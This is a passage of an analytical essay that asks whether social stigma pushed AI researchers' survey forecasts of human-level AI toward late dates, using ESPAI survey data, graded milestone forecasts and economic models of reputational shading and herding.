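# Did stigma push expert forecasts of AI toward late dates?

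## The surveys and the claim that stigma shaped them

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, and it is called long if that date is far off and short if it is soon. The main evidence on what AI researchers expect comes from questionnaires emailed to people who publish at the field's leading conferences. The longest series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. In the first two rounds, in 2016 and the summer of 2022, the respondents taken together put human-level AI about four decades away.

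Some of the nearer forecasts proved too late. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, reported that researchers in the 2016 round expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that wrote such essays on request, in November 2022, more than three years early, though the quality of the essays was debatable. In October 2023, fourteen months after the 2022 round, AI Impacts put mostly identical questions to a larger group. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found that the forecast for human-level AI, meaning a 50% chance of machines outdoing people at every task, had come forward from 2060 to 2047, after moving by one year over the previous six.

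One explanation for the late dates is that researchers who said before late 2022 that human-level AI might come soon risked losing standing, funding or credibility. On this view, experts gave later dates than they believed likely, or never worked out the case for early ones.

### What the surveys measured

The central ESPAI question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." In the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the organisers asked respondents to leave aside tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

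Other respondents are asked about full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Although the two events sound similar, the 2023 respondents put FAOL at 2116, about seventy years after HLMI. In public debate, people more often use a third term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. On a literal reading, HLMI is harder to reach than AGI because "every task" includes manual work and the machines must also be cheaper than human workers.

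*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler et al., 2022) reports a survey of a similar group of researchers, conducted between the first two ESPAI rounds. The table lists this survey with the four ESPAI rounds. The last column gives the year in which the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance of HLMI.

| Survey | Fielded | People contacted | Responses (share of those contacted) | 50% chance of HLMI |
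|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | May–June 2016 | Authors at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS (then NIPS) and ICML | 352 (21%) | 2061 |
| 2019 survey | September–October 2019, part repeated in March 2020 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 524 (20%), with 296 in the analysis | 2060, on a looser definition |
| ESPAI 2022 | Summer 2022 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 | 2060 |
| ESPAI 2023 | October 2023 | Authors at six venues: NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the journal JMLR | 2,778 | 2047 |
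| ESPAI 2024 | December 2024 | Authors at the same six venues | 2,052 (10%), with 1,580 in the analysis | 2042 (second-hand) |

AI Impacts published the last round only in September 2026. Its date and response rate come second-hand from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article on the results. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* confirms the number of respondents in the analysis. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* first gave the wait as 37 years, or until 2059, but small corrections to the code and data later moved the date to 2060.

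The 2019 row is not directly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues asked new respondents about "human-level" machine intelligence, which arrives when machines can do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That is an easier bar than every task, so one would expect an earlier date, but the respondents gave practically the same one. The team also used the 2016 definition to resurvey people who had answered in 2016, and matched 49 of them to their old answers. As a group, these 49 had moved from 2062 to 2076. The shift is not statistically significant with so few people, but it gives no sign that researchers were moving towards earlier dates.

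Researchers' forecasts for nearer milestones did change. The 2016 respondents had put an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller at 2059, and the 2019 respondents put it at 2034, a change that Zhang and colleagues tentatively connect with progress in language models. So researchers revised their language forecasts but kept the same date for general human-level AI. A stigma attached to forecasts of human-level AI but not to narrower ones would produce this pattern, and so would a habit of placing human-level AI a few decades away, whatever the year.

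The forecasts also depend on who answers the surveys. Grace and colleagues compared their 2016 respondents with 399 researchers who had not responded and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country, but this comparison could not detect differences in opinion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, which would make the dates too early. The 2024 round probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies. According to Portfolio, the survey's organisers think this is because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the sample is drawn. If company researchers expect faster progress than academics do, their under-representation would make the combined date later even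 without stigma.

### How answers become a date

Each respondent gives three forecasts that pair a number of years with a probability. Half the respondents see fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and say how many years it will take for the event to become that likely. The other half see fixed intervals, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and give the probability that the event will have happened by the end of each.

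The analysts then fit a smooth curve through each person's three points. The curve, a gamma cumulative distribution, starts at zero today and rises towards 100%, and it shows the probability that this person would give for any year in between. Write $F_i(t)$ for the probability that respondent $i$ gives to HLMI arriving within $t$ years. The combined ESPAI forecast for $n$ respondents is the plain average

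$$F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t),$$

and the date in the table is the year in which $F(t)$ passes 50%. That year is the median of the averaged curve, which is easy to confuse with the answer of the middle respondent. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI within 20 years at 90%, 40% and 20%. The average is 50%, so the combined forecast says 20 years, although two of the three think HLMI will probably take longer.

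Zhang and colleagues combined their curves differently, taking the median of each of the gamma curve's two parameters, shape and scale, across respondents. This makes the result less sensitive to extreme answers. Applied to the 2016 data, their method gives a 50% date of 2058 instead of 2061, so the choice of method has little effect on that date. Both methods also assume that HLMI will eventually arrive, which could matter more. A gamma curve always reaches 100%, so it cannot represent a respondent's view that HLMI may never come.

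A 50% date also gives little information about how soon respondents thought HLMI might come. The average forecast in 2016 gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years, by 2061, but also a 10% chance of arriving within nine, by 2025.

Grace and colleagues note that conference authors are experts in AI research but not in forecasting AI. Some studies therefore put the same questions to superforecasters, people whose short-range forecasts have been unusually accurate but who usually do not specialise in AI.

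### The claim and its proponents

The stigma claim appears mostly in online arguments and is seldom worked out as a theory. One commenter in a debate about timelines conceded that people who work on AI safety lean towards short timelines, partly through self-selection. But the commenter thought everyone else leans towards long ones, because they avoid ideas that sound weird, like to come across as sober sceptics, follow a "wanting-to-not-sound-like-a-crackpot" heuristic, and don't know the history of technology. The commenter suspected that the pressures towards late dates were stronger overall. This is a guess, with no measurements behind it, and only some of the biases it covers are social. The commenter recommended arguing about the evidence on AI directly instead of adjusting one's forecast for other people's supposed biases.

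A related complaint is that, before ChatGPT, moderates in the AI risk community settled on a forecast of AGI around mid-century with a small chance of disaster because it sounded reasonable to their peers. If that is right, some of the pressure came from within that community, as well as from academic colleagues who thought the subject silly.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, describes the older climate in the first post of her Substack newsletter. She writes that it "used to be a bold claim, requiring strong evidence," to say that anything like human-level AI might appear in the first half of this century. Opponents replied that nothing pointed to very advanced AI within, say, thirty years, and that people should focus on present problems such as bias, surveillance and poor working conditions. Depending on the speaker, concerns about AGI "might be banished forever" as science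 fiction or put off until later. Toner documents this dismissal but does not argue that it distorted anyone's forecast, and she calls the old dispute a perfectly sensible one between two positions.

Her recollection dates from after ChatGPT, when it is easy to remember the sceptics as scornful, but some evidence from the time supports it. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier survey, Müller and Bostrom (2016) say they surveyed experts because some people worried about machines of human level or beyond within a few decades, while in other quarters "these issues are ignored or considered science fiction." Toner cites a post from the same year that spends 8,500 words defending the claim that advanced AI had a greater than 10% chance of arriving by 2036. That length suggests the writer did not expect readers to take the claim for granted.

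The 8,500-word public defence looks odd beside that year's survey. Respondents to the 2016 ESPAI, answering in confidence, gave HLMI an average 10% chance by 2025, and so a higher chance by 2036. The definitions differ, and a minority of enthusiasts can produce an average of 10%. Still, the claim defended at such length already followed from researchers' combined private answers. This fits a penalty for saying such things publicly, but fits less well with a penalty strong enough to keep early dates out of the survey answers.

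These statements show that some people dismissed the subject, but not that any researcher lost a grant or a job over a forecast. Dismissal is not necessarily a penalty. A commenter on Toner's post described a much more recent case, in which someone asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them. They laughed, and the answer was "not in our lifetimes." Such laughter may well discourage junior physicists from sharing short timelines, but the physicists may have laughed only because they sincerely thought the idea absurd.

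### Error and bias

A forecast error is the gap between what someone forecast and what happened. A bias is a systematic gap, caused by some distorting influence, between what someone forecast and what the evidence they had supported. The stigma claim is that the forecasts were biased, and the essays that ChatGPT wrote in 2022 show only that they were wrong.

Suppose the evidence available in 2016 pointed to 2026 as the year by which AI had an even chance of writing good school essays. A researcher who forecasts 2026 is unbiased, even though she turns out to be about four years off when AI writes such essays in 2022. A colleague who reads the evidence the same way but says 2035 for fear of looking foolish is biased, and he is also further off. If progress had stalled and AI had not written good essays until 2035, his forecast would have been exactly right by luck and hers nine years off, though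 neither would have reasoned any differently.

Measuring the bias in a forecast requires an estimate of what the evidence supported when the forecast was made, so the size of the error is not enough. People disagree about that estimate even in hindsight. The same problem applies to the thirteen-year revision between 2022 and 2023. By October 2023 the respondents had seen ChatGPT and GPT-4, the stronger model OpenAI released in March 2023. Even researchers with no fear of ridicule should have changed their dates after seeing these systems. The two dates alone are not enough to determine how much of the revision came from ordinary learning and how much from relief that the subject had become respectable.

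A penalty could also have existed without changing any survey answers, or it could have moved them by two years when the error was twenty. Four other explanations could account for the same error. Researchers give very different dates for what looks like the same event when the question is worded differently, so part of the lateness may come from the questionnaire. Respondents may also have anchored on a salient number or a habitual distance, such as "a few decades", instead of working forward from the evidence. Or the uncertainty may have been real, and the rapid progress after 2022 was one of the outcomes to which a careful forecaster had rightly given a modest probability. Finally, researchers may have missed the trends. In 2017, Grace and colleagues pointed to regular improvement in areas such as game-playing and computer vision, which experts could have used in their predictions.

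## How large the forecasting error was

The survey dates for human-level AI are still decades away, so nobody can check them yet. The ESPAI rounds also included forecasts for 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a bestseller, and many of the forecast dates have now passed. These forecasts are the best available measure of how far off the researchers were, and in which direction.

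Each respondent saw four randomly chosen milestones and estimated when each would become feasible. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) defines a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. Feasibility is therefore easier to confirm than to rule out, because labs may not have tried a task that none of them has done.

### The 2016 forecasts

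In June 2023 the writer and psychiatrist Scott Alexander graded both the 2016 and the 2022 answers in *Through a Glass Darkly*. He compared the year in which AI reached each milestone with the year by which the median respondent had given it a 50% chance. He judged that the 2016 panel had done very well, with six errors towards optimism and six towards pessimism. It was badly wrong only about the video game Angry Birds. Respondents had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players by 2022, but it still had not by mid-2023.

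Alexander's table gives a different total. AI reached six milestones before their median year, two in that year (the school essay and poker), and three no more than a year after it. Five more were still unmet after their median year, as arguably was translation, whose median was 2023. That makes eight or nine late milestones and six early ones. His figure of six late milestones is correct if he ignored the three near misses and counted translation, but he does not say he did. The table below sorts his grades by area and counts translation as overdue.

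| Area (milestones) | Early | In the median year | Late | Overdue in mid-2023 | Median in 2024–2026 | Median after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and code (12) | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Images and speech (5) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mathematics and physics (3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Games (7) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Robotics (3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Songs (2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
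| All (32) | 6 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 11 | 4 |

All six early milestones involve text, code, images or speech, while four of the six overdue ones are games or robotics. Two of the early ones are doubtful. Alexander's 2016 table lists AI as having rebuilt a 3D scene from a video in 2021 and transcribed accented speech in 2022, but his 2022 table lists both as still to come. Excluding them leaves the 2016 panel with four early milestones and eight or nine late ones, which would mean it expected slightly too much of AI.

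The choice of medians makes a larger difference. Alexander's come from the half of the respondents who named years for fixed probabilities. Levermore (2023), of Rethink Priorities, lists the same figures, except that he gives 2021 for the computer game StarCraft and Alexander gives 2020. The half who gave probabilities for fixed years tended towards later dates. In their paper on the 2016 round, Grace and colleagues averaged the two halves, which gave 2026 for the school essay. By that median, the forecast that Alexander admires as exactly right was about three years too late. Translation and phone banking also drop off the overdue list, because their combined medians fall in 2024.

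With the combined medians, roughly eight milestones had come early by mid-2023 and four were overdue, so the survey leans towards pessimism by about two to one. With the medians Alexander used, it leans slightly towards optimism. Both sets are based on few respondents. Where the paper gives a number, between 24 and 52 people considered each milestone, which leaves perhaps 12 to 26 for each of the medians Alexander used. "No clear lean" is still a fair description, but partly because there were so few respondents.

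Levermore graded the 2016 forecasts independently in February 2023. He counted 10 milestones as met, the same ones as Alexander apart from the school essay, where the forecasts implied about nine. He also calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability given to each event and what happened:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability given to milestone $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if AI had reached it and 0 if not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who gives every milestone 50% scores 0.25. The panel scored 0.21. Levermore then lengthened every forecast wait by half, which worsened the score to 0.27, and shortened every wait by the same factor, which worsened it to 0.29. If the panel's forecasts had been systematically too late, shortening the waits should have improved the score.

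The 2016 panel got the overall pace about right but was worse at predicting which milestones would come first. When Levermore shuffled the dates among the milestones, the score rose from 0.21 to 0.31, which he takes as slight evidence that the respondents knew which areas would move fastest. But someone who knew only that AI would reach 10 of the 32 milestones, and gave each one a 31% chance, would also have scored 0.21. Levermore notes that text and code advanced faster than the panel expected, while games and robotics advanced more slowly.

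### The 2022 forecasts and scoring too soon

Only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had also answered in 2016, so the two panels were mostly different people. Alexander found that nine milestones had come earlier than the 2022 panel's median forecasts and none had come later. Eight of the nine had come before the date by which the panel gave them even a 10% chance of happening.

When Alexander graded the 2022 panel's forecasts in June 2023, he counted nine milestones as early and none as late, but no milestone could yet have been late. A milestone counts as early as soon as AI reaches it ahead of its median year, but it counts as late only once that year has passed, and the earliest of the 32 medians was 2024, for Angry Birds. A panel with perfect judgement would also have shown a few early milestones and no late ones at that point, because some events happen before their even-odds date. It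 is therefore unfair to the 2022 panel to compare this result with the mixed record of the 2016 panel, whose forecasts had had seven years to go wrong in both directions.

The 10% dates provide a better test because a forecaster can fail it within months. If the panel's probabilities were sound, each milestone had one chance in ten of arriving before its 10% date. Over 32 milestones that gives

$$32 \times 0.1 = 3.2$$

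expected arrivals of this kind, and that is the total over all time. By June 2023 the expected number was lower still, since many of the 10% dates probably lay further ahead. Eight had happened. If the milestones were independent of each other, the chance of eight or more would be about 1%. (Alexander speaks of a 90% confidence interval, but a range from the 10% date to the 90% date covers 80%. The calculation needs only the one-in-ten chance at the early end.)

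Some of this excess reflects gaps in respondents' knowledge of their field rather than poor foresight, because AI had already reached three of the nine milestones when the survey went out. Excluding those three leaves 29 milestones, of which 2.9 would be expected to arrive before their 10% dates. Five or six did, depending on whether the one milestone inside the panel's range was among the three. If milestones were independent, a well-calibrated panel would have a 16% chance of five or more arriving that early and a 6% chance of six or more.

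The milestones were also not independent. ChatGPT alone met five of the remaining six, which were sorting long lists of numbers, answering factoid questions, answering open-ended factual questions, handling questions with no agreed answer, and explaining a program's moves in a game. Anyone who failed to foresee a chatbot of that quality would have missed all five. Dependence does not change the expected number, but it makes a large excess much less surprising. The 2022 panel therefore had one very large surprise, in language, and its record is much weaker evidence of bad calibration than eight separate errors would be.

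The error was still large. The panel's median forecasts put the five ChatGPT milestones roughly four, five, five, nine and ten years away, but ChatGPT appeared less than four months after the survey closed. Across all nine early milestones, the typical gap between forecast and arrival was five years. That figure shows how far off the panel was on those nine, but it exaggerates the panel's average error because it leaves out every milestone that AI had not yet reached.

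By Alexander's dating, AI reached none of the 32 milestones in the year after the 2016 survey and six in the year after the 2022 survey, although the two panels had given broadly similar waits for most of the near-term items. Alexander also finds only a weak correlation, of 0.1 to 0.2, between the order in which the 2022 panel expected AI to reach the milestones, starting with Angry Birds, and the order in which AI reached them.

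The 2022 panel put both of the doubtful milestones, the 3D scenes and the speech transcription, at 2027. If AI had already managed them, as in Alexander's first table, the panel had eleven early milestones instead of nine. Alexander's 2022 medians are harder to check than his 2016 ones because Grace and colleagues, in their paper on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, plot them in a chart without listing the numbers. They do report later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks they compare with 2016, which fits Alexander's finding that most of the dates had slipped.

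### What has come due by late 2026

Both gradings stop in 2023. Since then, most of the 2016 panel's dates have come due. On the medians that Alexander and Levermore used, the panel gave 28 of the 32 milestones an even chance of happening by 2026. The four exceptions are translating a newly discovered language, writing a bestseller, matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition (a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates) and proving publishable theorems. The panel's dates for those four are after 2026, so far they can only have been too late, not too early. The table gives dates for the milestones that matter most to a new grading.

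| Milestone | Even odds, 2016 panel | 90% sure, 2016 panel | Even odds, 2022 panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2051 | 2071 | 2027 |
| Prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2066 | 2106 | 2037 |
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2026 | 2036 | 2029 |
| Compose a song that passes for a given artist's | 2026 | 2036 | 2027 |
| Fold laundry | 2021–22 | 2026 | 2027 |
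| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |

The 2016 panel's largest error is likely to be in mathematics. If an AI matches the best Putnam entrants before the end of 2026, it will beat the panel's forecast by about 25 years, far more than any gap in Alexander's tables, and the 2022 forecast by only a year or so. If an AI meets the milestone for publishable theorems by then, the margins will be at least 40 years for the 2016 forecast and 11 years for the 2022 one. That milestone requires a system to choose for itself what to prove and to produce such theorems routinely and autonomously, so a handful of proofs with human guidance would not meet it. In October 2023, according to Grace and colleagues, researchers still put it 22 years away.

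The 2016 panel erred in the other direction on five tasks, forecasting them too early. Alexander found that by mid-2023 AI had not managed laundry folding, StarCraft, Angry Birds, phone banking, or learning Atari games in 20 minutes. All five therefore took longer than the panel forecast, even if AI has managed them since. The panel gave a 90% chance that AI would manage Angry Birds by 2022 and each of the other four by mid-2026. If AI still cannot do one of these tasks, the panel was badly overconfident about it.

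These late grades are less secure than the early ones. A task counted as "feasible" if a leading lab could do it within a year of choosing to, and perhaps no leading lab cared enough about Angry Birds to try. Alexander's table also describes some tasks differently from the survey. It has a robot folding laundry as well as the best humans, but the survey required only the quality and speed of the median clothing-store employee. The survey's StarCraft task is harder than his label suggests, because the program has to play from a video of the screen.

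The two song milestones are borderline. Under Alexander's medians, a convincing AI song by the end of 2026 counts as on time or early, and the lack of one counts as a miss. The combined medians for both songs are in 2027.

Late 2026 is still too soon to score the 2022 panel fairly. Only six of its 32 medians fall before 2027, and AI reached four of those milestones early. The other two, Angry Birds and StarCraft, are the only ones on which the panel could already have been too optimistic. Another 16 medians fall in 2027, including those for laundry, phone banking, Lego assembly and the Putnam. Until that year is over, any count of early and late milestones will be biased towards showing that the panel was too pessimistic.

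### Why the dates for human-level AI cannot be scored

None of the 50% dates for HLMI has arrived. The only HLMI date to have passed is the 2016 panel's 10% date, 2025, and an event with a 10% chance should fail to happen nine times out of ten. The 2022 and 2023 rounds gave 10% dates of 2029 and 2027. Even if HLMI arrived before one of those dates, it would count only modestly against the forecast, because it would be a single event to which the panel had given a small but real chance.

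The thirteen-year revision of 2023 shows only that the forecast changed, and the later forecast may be the worse of the two. People often treat the revision as a measure of the error in 2022 because there is no outcome to compare the forecast with. Alexander describes a case on Metaculus, a website that scores its users' predictions. The users' date for a modest version of general AI started at 2055 and fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. It then climbed most of the way back, for no reason that Alexander could find, before falling again in April 2022. If each revision measured the error in earlier forecasts, the climb would have shown that the 2033 forecast was about 15 years too early, and the next fall would have shown that it was roughly right.

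A forecast date can also move because the forecaster changes the question. Between 2020 and 2022, Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a report on AI timelines for the charitable foundation Open Philanthropy, moved her median from around 2050 to 2040. By Alexander's account, one of her four reasons was that she had adopted a less demanding definition of transformative AI, and that part of the change isn't evidence of an error in her first forecast.

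The milestone forecasts are a partial check on how much the 2023 respondents had learned. Grace and colleagues found that between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, 21 of the 32 milestone dates moved earlier and 11 moved later, for an average shift of one year earlier, while the HLMI date moved thirteen years earlier. The difference is smaller in proportion to the expected wait. The wait for HLMI had been 38 years and fell by about a third, while a milestone five years away that moves one year earlier loses a fifth of its wait. Respondents who simply concluded that everything would go faster would also have moved the distant dates by more years than the near ones, so the larger HLMI shift need not mean that something other than new evidence, such as a fading penalty for early answers, affected the HLMI forecasts.

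### What the error means for the stigma claim

AI researchers have forecast some advances too late and others too early. In 2016 they made both errors on individual tasks. In 2022 they missed an imminent leap in language models, whereas their predecessors had been too optimistic about games and robotics. Fear of sounding naive about AI should have pushed all of these forecasts later, including those for robotics. Misjudging one technology would produce errors mainly where that technology was strong, which is closer to what happened.

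The contrast between the two panels also counts against the stigma claim. If stigma was the main reason for late dates, the panel that faced more of it should have erred further in that direction. Talk of AGI seems to have been no more respectable in 2016 than in 2022. Toner's memories of the older climate suggest this, as does Müller and Bostrom's complaint that some people treated the subject as science fiction. The surveys also point that way, since the share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022. Yet the 2016 panel forecast near-term milestones reasonably well, while the 2022 panel was proved wrong within months.

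This evidence is indirect, because support for safety research is not the same as tolerance for early dates. Even in 2016, AI Impacts noted a recent perception that AI risk had become a mainstream concern among researchers, and it took its own survey answers as confirmation that support was widespread. The penalty might still have grown between the two rounds in a way these figures don't capture. The stigma explanation would then hold, but someone would have to show that the penalty grew.

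Defenders of the stigma claim have a better reply. They can say that researchers lose standing for predicting human-level AI, but not for predicting that AI will write a good school essay, so the milestones are the wrong place to look for a penalty. That may well be right, but then the milestone errors are not evidence of stigma and need some other explanation. If ordinary misjudgement could put researchers five or ten years out on questions that carried no penalty, it could also have put them out on HLMI. That leaves stigma to explain only the HLMI dates, and there is no outcome to measure those against. The case for a penalty there has to rest on how the answers vary with who is asking, who is listening and what forecasters could lose by giving an early date.

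## How a social penalty could change a forecast

A researcher who expects to be penalized for saying that human-level AI may come soon can avoid the penalty in several ways. She can give a later date than she believes. She can answer honestly but keep her reasons to herself, so that her colleagues never hear the case for an early date. She can leave the field or ignore the questionnaire. Or she can come to agree that early dates are unserious and stop thinking about the question. Each of these would make a survey's combined date later, and all but the first could do so even if every respondent answered honestly.

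### Shading

Shading means reporting a date somewhere between the one a forecaster has in mind and one nobody would object to, because the forecaster expects to lose standing by giving the first. A small model with invented numbers illustrates this compromise. It does not estimate how AI researchers behave.

Suppose a respondent believes the date is $m$, the respectable date is $n$, and she reports $r$. She dislikes misstating her belief and she dislikes standing out, and each cost grows with the square of the distance. If $k$ is the weight she puts on standing out, she chooses $r$ to minimise

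$$(r-m)^2 + k(r-n)^2.$$

The minimum lies where the derivative, $2(r-m) + 2k(r-n)$, equals zero, which gives

$$r = \frac{m + kn}{1 + k}.$$

If a forecaster believes the right date is 2035, the respectable date is 2060, and she sets $k$ at 0.5, she will report about 2043. That is eight years later than she believes, or about a third of the way to the respectable date. She would report 2035 if there were no penalty and 2060 if the penalty were overwhelming.

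The reported date alone doesn't show whether a respondent shaded their forecast. A report of 2043 could come from someone who believes 2043 and fears no penalty, or from someone who believes 2027 and sets $k$ at 1. Detecting shading requires comparing answers from the same people, or similar people, in settings where the penalty differs.

The formula also moves late dates earlier. With the same $k$, someone who believes 2090 reports 2080. Shading therefore brings the answers closer together, and it makes their average later only if the respectable date is later than the average private belief.

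Shading can last only if something other than the surveys also keeps the respectable date late. Suppose everyone privately believes 2035 and the respectable date starts at 2060. The first survey gives 2043. If respondents then treat 2043 as the respectable date, the next survey gives 2038 and the one after that 2036, so the shading has almost disappeared. Statements by famous researchers could keep the respectable date late. So could pluralistic ignorance, in which the members of a group misjudge what the others believe, and each thinks that the rest are more sceptical than they are. In the ESPAI rounds, the HLMI date moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, so either there was little shading to begin with or something of this kind kept the respectable date late.

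### Reputation in economic forecasting

Economists have modelled in more detail how concern for reputation affects judgements about the future. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argued that managers who worry about their standing in the labour market may copy other managers' investments and ignore their own good information. In their model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Each is either smart or dumb but doesn't know which. Smart managers receive useful signals about whether the investment will pay, and dumb ones receive noise. Employers judge both managers by their choices and the result.

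If smart managers tend to receive the same signals, including the same misleading ones, two managers who disagree look less likely to be smart. The second manager can avoid that impression by copying the first. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that herding needs weaker assumptions than Scharfstein and Stein supposed. The second manager will sometimes copy the first even if their signals are independent, except when the starting odds take one particular value. A young AI researcher whose famous colleagues have already said that AGI is decades away is in much the same position as the second manager.

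Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, then found a motive for shading that does not depend on having anyone to copy. Their forecaster shares a general expectation $\mu$ with her audience and also has private evidence pointing to $s$. Her honest forecast is a weighted average,

$$h = ws + (1-w)\mu, \qquad w = \frac{\tau}{\tau+\nu},$$

where $\tau$ is the precision of her private evidence and $\nu$ the precision of the shared expectation. (Precision is one divided by the variance, so a higher number means more reliable information.)

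Take a shared expectation of 2060, private evidence that points to 2030, and equal precision. Her honest forecast is 2045. An audience that trusts her will work backwards from 2045 and conclude that her evidence pointed to 2030. But she herself thinks 2030 is probably too early, so she expects her evidence to look poor once the truth is known. She would look better informed if the audience thought that her evidence had pointed to 2045, her own best guess. She can create that impression by reporting a date halfway between 2045 and 2060, about 2052. In general, she reports

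$$d = w^2 s + (1-w^2)\mu.$$

This is the same report as in the simple model with $m = h$, $n = \mu$ and $k = \nu/\tau$. She shades her report more when her own evidence is weaker compared with what everybody already expects.

Shading a forecast towards the consensus works only on people who take the forecast at face value. If the audience expects shading and corrects for it, the forecaster can no longer convey exactly what she knows. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's example, she can credibly convey only whether her evidence points above or below the shared expectation. Forecasts then become vaguer, but they do not lean towards the consensus.

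Competition has the opposite effect. If the most accurate forecaster wins a prize but must split it with anyone who made the same forecast, a correct guess near the consensus earns little because many others made it too. Forecasters therefore give their private evidence more weight than they would in an honest forecast. With the numbers above, the weight rises from 0.5 to about 0.62 and the forecast moves from 2045 to about 2041. An AI pundit who hopes to be remembered as the one who got it right has this incentive.

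Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, combined the two motives, caution and competition, in one model and estimated it from the growth forecasts that *Business Week* collected each year from 1972 to 2004. By their estimate, an honest forecaster would have given her private evidence a weight of about 0.13, but the forecasters gave it about 0.27. Competition seems to have outweighed caution among these economists, though overconfidence alone would have produced the same pattern. We therefore can't assume that concern for reputation always moves forecasts toward the consensus.

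Growth forecasts, unlike AGI forecasts, can be checked within about a year. Marinovic and colleagues point out that if nobody ever observed the outcome, forecasters who cared only about reputation would always repeat the shared expectation. A contest also offers little reward if nobody will judge it for forty years. In theory, the pull towards consensus should therefore be strongest for forecasts like the HLMI date and weaker for milestones due within a few years.

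Even then, forecasters are pulled towards the shared expectation, not towards late dates as such. In the combined model, forecasts are right on average because forecasters whose evidence points early and those whose evidence points late shade their forecasts in opposite directions. To get a systematic slant, Marinovic and colleagues had to add an audience that rewards one. They cite research finding that more optimistic stock analysts have had more successful careers, even after allowing for accuracy. A general wish to look competent is not enough to make forecasts late on average, so the stigma claim requires an audience that prefers late dates whether or not they are accurate.

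Older economic forecasters tend to depart further from the consensus, which fits the idea that younger ones have more to lose by doing so. If AI researchers shade their forecasts toward the consensus for the same reason, graduate students' dates should cluster more tightly than professors'.

Anonymity may not make forecasters honest. Marinovic and colleagues report, citing industry experts, that forecasters often give anonymous surveys the same numbers they have already prepared for publication. Most conference authors have never published a date for HLMI, so they have no earlier forecast to stay consistent with, but a prominent researcher with a known position might well repeat it.

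### Withheld arguments

A researcher risks very little by answering a survey confidentially, but an article arguing that AGI is near appears under her name. People with evidence for early dates might therefore answer surveys candidly but publish nothing on the subject. Their colleagues would then form honest opinions from published work that leaves out this evidence.

Suppose ten researchers each hold one piece of evidence. Five pieces point to 2035 and five to 2055, so the average is 2045. If four of the five researchers with early evidence don't publish it, the average of the remaining six pieces is about 2052. A colleague who bases her forecast on everything in print will then give a date about seven years later than the full evidence supports. Promising her anonymity would not change her forecast, because she is already reporting what she believes. An outsider who relied on the same literature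 would make the same mistake.

A penalty can't change forecasts this way if the evidence is public anyway. Anyone could have plotted the published benchmark results that Grace and colleagues pointed to in 2017, whether or not somebody wrote an essay about them. Readers can also allow for the silence if they know that one side is penalized for speaking. A single publication can also end the silence. Toner's example of a long public defence of an early date is from 2016, so the silence was never complete. Withholding affects forecasts most when only a company has the evidence, or when it takes a long and unfashionable argument to see what the evidence means.

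Silence of this sort could also end abruptly. Some people in the AI risk debate compare it to bystanders at an emergency who wait for somebody else to react and take each other's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. Once one respected person speaks, others who were privately worried can follow with little penalty.

But people keep quiet for reasons other than stigma. In a 2019 debate about timelines, some participants defended secrecy by arguing that explaining how two techniques might combine to produce AGI would help somebody combine them. Another participant put a significant probability on short timelines but declined to give his reasons because they were too complicated to convey.

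Evidence can also stay private when nobody has a motive to hide it. In their comment on Scharfstein and Stein, Ottaviani and Sørensen describe statistical herding, in which people see each other's decisions but not the evidence behind them. Once enough people have made the same choice, it makes sense for the next person to follow them whatever her own evidence suggests, and from then on nobody learns anything new from others' choices. If AI researchers heard each other's forecast dates but seldom the reasons for them, the whole field could have settled on a poor forecast without any social penalty. Unpublished arguments are therefore weak evidence of stigma unless the people who held them back explain why.

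### Selection

Selection changes who answers the survey without changing anyone's answer. People who expect AI soon might never have entered academic research, might have left because colleagues thought them odd, or might have deleted the survey email.

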